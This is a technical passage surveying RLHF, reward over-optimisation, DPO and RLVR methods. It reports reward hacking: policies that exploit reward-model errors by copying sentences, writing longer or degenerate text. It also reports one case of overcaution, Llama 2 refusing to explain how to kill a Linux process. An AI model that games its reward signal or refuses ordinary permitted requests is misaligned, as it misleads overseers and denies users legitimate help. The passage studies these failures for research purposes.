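Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Raters chose the best of four continuations of a passage. They preferred text from a model trained using 5,000 of these choices to the original model's text 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

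Summarisation was harder. With 60,000 judgements, the models became "smart copiers", as the researchers called them, and lifted whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the source's first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Some raters apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and the reward model learned this shortcut along with the rest of their behaviour.

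In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked much more closely with raters, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The team collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO with a KL penalty. Raters preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger.

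Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries. For the team's larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the advantage over supervised training. The reward model also favoured long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries, so the experiment did not show whether raters' time was better spent comparing summaries or writing them.

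*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these rankings, then used PPO to train the policy on the reward model's scores. It called the resulting models InstructGPT.

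Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given examples of the task in its prompt. These comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RL, but raters also preferred models trained with PPO to those that had only supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT got worse at some standard language tasks, and the team recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL stage.

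The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on four groups of contractors predicted a fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so they had learned more than individual tastes. But all the contractors worked for the same project, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method aligned the model with a specific group, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

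### Over-optimisation

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting the model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they trained policies against an early reward model. Summaries improved at first, but further optimisation made them worse. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people disliked.

Human judgements are too expensive to measure this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a model. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true reward and labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

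They used two ways of optimising. One was PPO, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the fitted curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

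where α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1, and falls back to 0 at d = 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

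Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings.

Random errors alone could not explain why the gold score fell. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would still bring half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like those in the reward model's training data.

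The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one: the best achievable gain grows roughly as

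√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The best of N random draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(ln N), and choosing a response with the help of comparisons has a similar limit. Increasing M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles ln M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41%, provided K is large enough. The rule also implies that developers should let a policy move further from its starting point when they have more comparisons, but only in proportion to ln M.

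Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains for the smallest proxy, but a formula using ln M instead of its square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy with RL.

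New comparisons help, as they did in *Pong*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the one before.

### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) treat over-optimisation as part of a wider problem they call objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward, and then judge the finished model with other tests. They often assume that improving one of these measures improves the others. Reward models typically predicted only 60–75% of new comparisons correctly, and the policy could learn to reproduce their errors. The chat model Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

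A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. When 17 reward models were tested in PPO, the score identified the weak ones but could not separate the decent from the good. Some of the top scorers barely helped, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

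*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient also depends on the distances between them. A reward model might score gibberish at −1 and the policy's usual responses at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. Its ranking could be perfect, but the policy would change slowly because its usual responses get nearly the same reward. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power −1/3, so this lower bound rises tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. Since the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to produce, a reward model that works well for training one policy can work poorly for another.

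### AI judges

A language model can also make the comparisons, which is much cheaper than paying people. Developers can train a reward model on its choices or use its judgments directly as rewards. Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, used a language model to compare responses for harmlessness according to a list of written principles. People still set the criteria for the comparisons, but they no longer label each pair.

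Malik and colleagues compared general-purpose language models, used as judges, with trained reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% on their benchmark, while the best trained reward model, with only 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. Gemini was better at judging mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but worse at noticing when a response had strayed from the question (80.5% against 98.4%).

AI judges are also subject to objective mismatch. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark accuracy, each used to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With one judge, the model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, but with the other, its average score on those tests collapsed. More labels from the same judge would reduce random errors but not its consistent biases.

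### Preferences without a single scale

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 provides a theoretical justification for the single score. It shows that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy certain axioms, including consistency across options. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, argues that the preferences used in RLHF shift over time, depend on how a question is framed and combine several qualities in one number, and so break essentially all of these axioms.

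A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would give the responses the same score.

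Even when preferences don't form a cycle, scoring responses on a single scale can contradict the majority's preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the model has no data on, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. If every pair is compared equally often, this means ranking responses by their average win rate. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others, so its average is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A.

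Pairwise comparisons may not even reveal that such groups exist. An even split between two responses could come from raters who are all indifferent or from two groups with opposite preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different kinds of rater requires rankings of at least three responses.

General preference models remove the single scale by predicting the result of each pairing directly. In the version that *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on, each response i has a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers, vᵢ and wᵢ, the score of response i against response j is

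s(i, j) = wᵢvⱼ − vᵢwⱼ.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, as it should. The model can also represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the three sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each can beat the next with a score of 0.87, which the logistic function turns into a preference of about 70%.

Without a single scale, there may be no best response to aim for, so Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies. Each tries to produce responses that beat the other's. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the objective, which in the notation for text is

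J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)] − τ KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

Policy π₁ is trained to raise J and π₂ to lower it, while τ sets the size of each policy's KL penalty. Against a fixed opponent, the reward for a response is its probability of winning, so policy-gradient methods still work. However, the reward changes whenever the opponent does.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. Without the KL terms, no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. For the three-rater cycle, this policy chooses A, B and C each a third of the time.

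Some evidence suggests that the approach helps in practice. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), choosing from 128 candidate responses with a Bradley–Terry reward scored 64.0%, while choosing by the equilibrium of a pairwise preference model scored 68.0%. The two methods used different preference predictors, which may explain part of the difference.

With the 60–40 split, the equilibrium without KL terms is to always choose A, because a majority of raters prefer A to each alternative. Bradley–Terry training favours B, which no rater ranks last, whereas 40% rank A last. Collecting more comparisons would not settle which response should get the higher reward, because the two methods combine the same preferences by different voting rules.

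## Is training on human preferences reinforcement learning?

Critics give three main reasons for saying that RLHF is not reinforcement learning, or barely counts as it. They point to the quality of its reward, to a supervised method that has the same solution, and to an interpretation of the KL penalty as statistical inference.

### Karpathy's objection

In an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, imagined training AlphaGo by RLHF. People would look at pairs of Go positions and say which they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, the developers would fit a reward model to these judgements and train the program to reach positions that the model scored highly.

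Karpathy expected this to fail for two reasons. First, a position that people like may not be a winning one. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check". Second, and worse, the program would soon find strange positions, unlike any that people had compared, that the reward model scored highly by accident. He said language models do the same, and may start to answer prompts with "The the the the the the". Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but the language model will find others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

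The experiments on over-optimisation support Karpathy's description of what happens. But they concern the quality of the reward, and a poor reward does not change the kind of learning. If the designer of the three-cell corridor puts the reward of 1 at the wrong exit, REINFORCE performs the same calculations, and the agent learns by trial and error to leave through that exit. Sutton and Barto place the calculation of the reward outside the agent and do not require the reward to capture what the designer wanted. In Karpathy's own example of an imaginary AlphaGo, the developers "run RL" against the reward model.

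Karpathy's argument shows why RLHF could not keep improving far beyond human level, as AlphaGo did. How much this matters depends on the task. A reader's approval is a poor measure of whether a proof is correct, but winning it is nearly the whole aim of a joke or a poem. Karpathy used a poem to explain why RLHF helps at all. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips, but they can pick the best of several.

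Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model at scale in an open domain. Developers soon trained models at scale on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. By December 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy was describing how this training led models to develop strategies that look like reasoning. He had also asked how to give an objective reward for a joke or a summary, which is still hard to do.

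### Direct preference optimisation

A year before Karpathy's post, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had shown how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model and without generating any text during training. They called their method, DPO, "RL-free". It starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF, J(π), whose best policy is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

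r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x).

Putting this expression back into the objective for a single prompt shows why π* is the best policy:

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change the term with Z(x). The KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when π and π* are the same.

The formula for the reward looks useless at first, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. However, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the formula into the usual loss for a reward model and put the policy they were training, π, in place of π*:

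L = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β ln(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

As before, y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other one. The reward is now β ln(π/π_ref), which researchers call the implicit reward. Developers can compute every term from stored responses, so they can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A small example shows that the two objectives agree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose B 73% of the time. The table compares four policies, with the DPO loss averaged over the raters' choices.

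| Probability of B | Implicit reward of B minus that of A | DPO loss | KL-penalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (reference) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 1.79 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The same policy minimises the loss and maximises the penalised reward. Under that policy, the implicit rewards differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

For each pair, a DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen response, y_w, and lowers that of the rejected one, y_l. The size of the update is proportional to σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. This weight is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.27 once the chosen response's implicit reward is higher by 1, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model's text could degenerate. DPO did at least as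 well as PPO in their tests of sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Does a shared optimum mean the same kind of learning?

DPO shows that developers can reach RLHF's solution by a supervised method, but that doesn't make PPO supervised learning. A programmer who knows the layout and rewards of the corridor can work out the best policy with pencil and paper, while Q-learning finds the same policy by trial and error. The shared answer is no reason to exclude Q-learning from reinforcement learning or to include the pencil-and-paper calculation.

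The two methods also share an optimum only under ideal conditions. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that the formula for π* assumes a search over all possible policies, but a real network can represent only some of them. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed the methods without this assumption, given unlimited data. If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy network cannot express the ideal policy, RLHF still finds the best policy available, while DPO may miss it. If the policy network is flexible enough but the reward model is not, DPO has the advantage because it never uses the faulty reward model.

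With limited data, the methods can differ even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task where the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n, whereas a suitable method of fitting the reward model reduces RLHF's error to about k ln d / n. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, k ln d is about 92, so RLHF needs roughly a hundredth as many comparisons, ignoring constants. The researchers designed the task to separate the methods, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is in practice, but their result proves that two procedures with the same optimum can learn at very different rates from the same comparisons.

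DPO and PPO also differ in how they treat responses that nobody has compared. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* that the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so both can become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the chosen response to 0.008 and the rejected one to 0.002. The loss falls, but half of their combined probability moves to responses that no rater saw. In PPO, the model could generate some of those responses and the reward model would score them, correctly or not, but DPO has no such step.

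Some researchers have argued the opposite, that DPO is itself reinforcement learning. *One Framework to Rule Them All* gives the chosen response a reward of +1 and the rejected one a reward of −1. With a baseline of 0, the DPO gradient then has the same form as the REINFORCE gradient, multiplied by the weight described above. The comparison leaves out that REINFORCE averages over responses the current policy generates, while DPO averages over a fixed collection. The disagreement is largely about whether this difference matters.

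In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO a second time, with each token as an action. In this version the best policy satisfies

β ln(π*(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V is the value of a state under the KL-penalised objective. When we add this up over a whole response, all the values cancel except that of the prompt. The prompt is the same for both responses, so its value cancels too and the DPO loss comes out unchanged. The team describes DPO as inverse Q-learning, because it works back from people's choices to the action values that would explain them. But the same paper shows that, under mild assumptions, any language model's outputs are the optimal action values for some reward function. That would include a model fresh from pretraining, so the fact that we can describe a model in RL's terms tells us nothing about how it learned.

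### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, reinterpret the formula for the best policy as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference begins with a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior probability by a number that reflects how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. In the formula for π*, the reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the number that reflects fit with the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

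For the two responses in the earlier example, the calculation runs as follows:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | e^(reward/0.5) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.45 |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 1.639. B has the higher reward, but the best policy still produces A slightly more often because A started out nine times as likely. A smaller β gives the reward more weight.

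Korbak and colleagues argue that RL by itself does not explain this well. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or divides it among responses that tie. Even with a perfect reward, a model asked for a poem would then always produce the same one. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks in which reward training made text less fluent or less varied. They also point to generative distributional control, a method that moves a model towards a target distribution. It has no equivalent RL objective, but its results were comparable to those of KL-penalised RL. They think KL-penalised RL works because it matches a distribution, since reward maximisation fails without the penalty and distribution matching works without RL.

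This view has some merit. In an ordinary MDP, the expected reward for an action in a given state doesn't depend on the policy. With the KL penalty, the net reward for a response is r − β ln(π/π_ref), which falls as the policy makes that response more likely. Korbak and colleagues accept that the objective can still be called an expected reward, but they see nothing in RL that motivates this particular reward.

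The equivalence is a poor reason to exclude RLHF, because it covers far more than RLHF. It belongs to a general approach called control as inference, which translates RL problems into Bayesian ones. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for the whole trajectory of an agent that takes many steps. If a Bayesian reading disqualified a method, it would also disqualify agents whose actions have lasting consequences, which are the standard case of reinforcement learning.

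The posterior also does not determine the method used to reach it. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering as an alternative to training. In the example, filtering would draw responses from the reference model, keep every B, and keep each A with a probability of e^−2, or about 0.135. From 1,000 draws, about 100 Bs and 122 As would remain, matching the 45% and 55% in the table without any learning. PPO approaches the same proportions by generating responses, scoring them and adjusting the policy. The Bayesian account explains the penalty's target well, but PPO still approaches that target by trial and error.

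Real training may not reach the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence holds as training converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Many recent recipes drop the penalty when answers can be checked, so they do not have this posterior as their target. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account did not explain why average reward in one set of experiments rose in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gave developers little help in choosing settings.

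### Where the information comes from

*RLHF without RL*, a 2024 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, answers "No, it is not" to the question of whether RLHF is really online RL. It also calls RLHF a contextual bandit at best, but it finds the flow of information "even more troubling". An agent that learns online usually discovers facts about an environment outside itself. In RLHF, the policy writes the responses and a fixed reward model scores them. Human judgement entered only once, when raters compared responses. From this point of view, the article says, it is no great surprise that supervised learning on those comparisons can do the same job.

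That verdict is limited to online RL. Offline RL, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier behavior, is also an established part of the field, and the article says that RLHF resembles offline RL or supervised learning.

The argument would also exclude AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, with a fixed program applying the rules and declaring the winner. Everything it learned was in some sense already contained in those rules, but it had to play to find it. A policy in RLHF likewise has to generate a response before it can receive a score, so it learns from evaluative feedback, which Sutton and Barto use to separate RL from supervised learning. The difference is in the quality of the reward, as Karpathy pointed out. The rules of Go give the correct winner of every game, while a reward model's score is a guess when a response is unlike those the model was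 trained on.

The article's complaint applies best to a single round of training, and developers often run several. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe an online form of DPO. The current policy generates new pairs of responses, people or an outside model compare them, developers use DPO to train the policy on the results, and the cycle repeats. They argue that learning from one fixed dataset is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the dataset covers the possible responses evenly, which is unrealistic when there are so many. In repeated rounds, the policy's current responses determine which comparisons it learns from next, so people can give new feedback on its behavior.

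Meta trained its Llama models in rounds of this kind. According to Interconnects' June 2026 podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Llama 2 went through several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO. Llama 3 went through six rounds, in which a reward model filtered new samples for supervised fine-tuning before the model was trained with DPO. Classifying repeated DPO by its loss function is awkward because each update is a supervised calculation on stored pairs, but over several rounds the model tries responses, receives judgements on them and tries again.

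### The argument over DPO and PPO

By late 2023, open models trained with DPO were doing well, and researchers argued in public about whether preference training needed RL. Lambert described the dispute in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, objected that DPO lacked exploration and a reward, which made it badly suited to initial training on real data. Over the next few days DPO's developers defended the method and proposed modifications. On 29 November the researcher Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was inherently necessary, and in early December DPO's developers posted new comparisons of DPO with its variants.

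Lambert thought the evidence could not settle the matter. Tülu 2, a DPO-trained model with 70 billion parameters, was on average about as good as the original ChatGPT. The developers of another model, Starling, had found no significant improvement from DPO in a preliminary test. PPO did slightly better than DPO in an Nvidia experiment, but Lambert considered the learning rate used for DPO high. He believed that shortages of data, software and good evaluations were holding open research back more than the choice of algorithm. He also saw a practical limitation in DPO. If developers collect preferences in a new form, someone has to derive a new loss, whereas RL can use any reward model that returns a number.

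When people complained that DPO was not RLHF, Lambert replied that RLHF was further from traditional RL than DPO was from RLHF. This is fair as a remark about what the methods are for, since RLHF and DPO share their data, preference model and objective, while traditional RL usually involves an environment that changes as the agent acts. The comparison is less clear if methods are judged by how the learner gets its feedback, because PPO trains on fresh samples in both RLHF and robotics, and the original DPO does not. The dispute mixed a question about performance with a question about names. Experiments can show which method trains the better model, but they cannot settle whether DPO is a form of reinforcement learning.

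### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

DPO remained common in smaller open recipes through 2025. Lambert lists SmolLM 3, released in July, and Olmo 3, released in November, which both applied it to written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning. Liquid AI's LFM2 applied a version of DPO to partly fresh samples before a final stage of RL on checkable answers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, released in December, combined DPO with a related classification loss in a single offline stage. In most DPO training, a strong language model now labels the preferences, so the feedback in RLHF often no longer comes from humans.

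The developers of the largest open models have mostly stopped using DPO. On the Interconnects podcast, Finbarr Timbers, who had worked with Lambert on Olmo 3, said that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes with DeepSeek-R1, and that developers now include preferences in the reward for the RL stage. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, for example, had three rounds of RL on checkable answers and one on software engineering, then a traditional RLHF stage that brought large gains.

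Lambert suspects that DPO helps most when a model has learned from the outputs of many other models and has small flaws to correct, and that it helps less in a cleaner training recipe. He says it can produce a solid model but not the best one. Timbers is less sure that the evidence explains the change, and thinks fashion may be part of the reason.

When developers include human preferences in the reward for a broader RL stage, the same policy-gradient method can train the model on both a preference model's score and a checker's result. Anyone who calls training on the checker's result reinforcement learning, but not training on the preference model's score, is classifying methods by the source of the reward.

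## Is training on checkable answers more than filtered supervised learning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that computes the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a stored one or by running the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek showed that this could work at scale when it released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Critics replied that the training was little more than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own correct answers.

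### DeepSeek-R1

The clearest evidence came from a companion model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any SFT. The team started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and used a template to prompt it for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own tags. The reward combined a score for a correct answer with a score for using the tags properly, so the content of the reasoning did not directly affect it. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies could exploit them in large training runs.

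R1-Zero's training used GRPO and lasted 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million responses. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the revised text of *DeepSeek-R1*. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. During training, the responses grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried other approaches.

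R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1, the best-known product of RLVR, in four stages. Its AIME score was 59.0% after SFT on a few thousand readable examples and 74.0% after RL on checkable questions. It rose to 78.1% after more SFT and to 79.8% after a last round of RL, which added preference rewards. The second round of SFT was filtered supervised learning, because DeepSeek had the model generate many responses and kept the best. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the resulting dataset had about 800,000 samples, including some on subjects other than reasoning.

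R1 addressed much of Karpathy's complaint, made five months earlier, that nobody had shown "actual RL" on a language model at scale. A stored answer to a mathematics problem stays just as reliable when the model writes something unusual, unlike a reward model's score. But R1 addressed the complaint only for some subjects. DeepSeek's training questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic, and the team left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct.

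### Keeping only the correct answers

Critics compare RLVR with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which developers have the model answer each question, usually several times, discard the wrong responses and run SFT on the rest. STaR, an early version from 2022, generates one response per question and restarts from the original pretrained model for each new round of training. RAFT, a later version, generates several responses per question and continues from the current model.

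DeepSeek's researchers had themselves pointed out how similar these methods are. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, writes the gradient of each method in one form:

E[(1/|y|) Σ c ∇ln π(yₜ | sₜ)],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response y, the sum runs over those tokens, and c is a coefficient. The methods differ in where the responses come from and in the value of c.

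| Method | Source of the responses | c if correct | c if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A fixed collection of examples | 1 | Not applicable |
| Rejection sampling | The model as it was before this training | 1 | 0 |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model | 1 | 0 |
| GRPO | The current model | Positive | Negative |

Rejection sampling can be described as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a filtered dataset or as reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes it as a form of REINFORCE with a reward of 1 or 0.

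### "RL in Name Only?"

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) turn this resemblance into an objection in *RL in Name Only?*, arguing that RLVR rests on two structural assumptions that remove what is distinctive about reinforcement learning. The first is that a state is just the sequence of actions so far, since the text consists of the prompt and the tokens the model has chosen. The second is that every token in a response receives an equal share of the final reward. Together, they say, these assumptions reduce the problem to a contextual bandit and GRPO to repeated SFT on filtered responses.

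The derivation starts from the full GRPO objective for a group of G responses:

J = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ {min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL}].

Here ρᵢₜ is PPO's probability ratio for token t of response i, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage. Samineni and colleagues first drop the KL penalty. They then assume that every ratio is within the clipping range, which leaves only ρᵢₜAᵢ inside the braces. Since Aᵢ is the same for every token in a response, it moves outside the inner sum. With rewards of 1 and 0, all the correct responses to a question share one advantage, A⁺, and all the wrong ones share another, A⁻:

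J = E[(1/G) {A⁺ Σ_correct (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ + A⁻ Σ_wrong (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢₜ}].

The gradient of each ratio is ρᵢₜ∇ln π, which is the SFT gradient for that token multiplied by the ratio. Training therefore makes tokens in correct responses more likely, as SFT would, and those in wrong responses less likely.

Dropping the KL penalty and ignoring the clipping are both approximations. The KL penalty would pull tokens back towards the reference model whether or not the answer was correct, but many RLVR recipes omit it, so dropping it still describes current practice fairly well. Ignoring the clipping changes nothing in the first update on fresh responses, when every ratio is 1, but it matters more when developers reuse a batch. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that adding the ratio to rejection sampling without clipping it made the results worse. Samineni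 and colleagues keep the clipping in their own experiments.

In the last step, Samineni and colleagues substitute fixed values for GRPO's A⁺ and A⁻ rather than deriving them. In GRPO, A⁺ and A⁻ depend on how often the model succeeds. With one correct response in four, they are 1.73 and −0.58. Samineni and colleagues use 0.5 and −0.5 for every question, the same weights that REINFORCE would use with rewards of 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of 0.5. Their version of SFT is thus very close to REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, and the calculation can be called by either name.

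The algebra also doesn't depend on the assumption about states. It requires only a reward with two values and equal credit for every action, and both conditions held when AlphaGo's policy network learned from games against its earlier versions. Every move had a return of +1 if the game was won and −1 if it was lost, so by the same argument AlphaGo was doing filtered imitation of its own games. The derivation describes well what a policy gradient does with a single final reward. But if it were a reason to exclude language models from reinforcement learning, it would also exclude AlphaGo, one of the field's standard examples.

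### The GSM8K and Countdown experiments

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, with 7,500 for training and about 1,000 for testing. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems that two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, solved.

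| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 0.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
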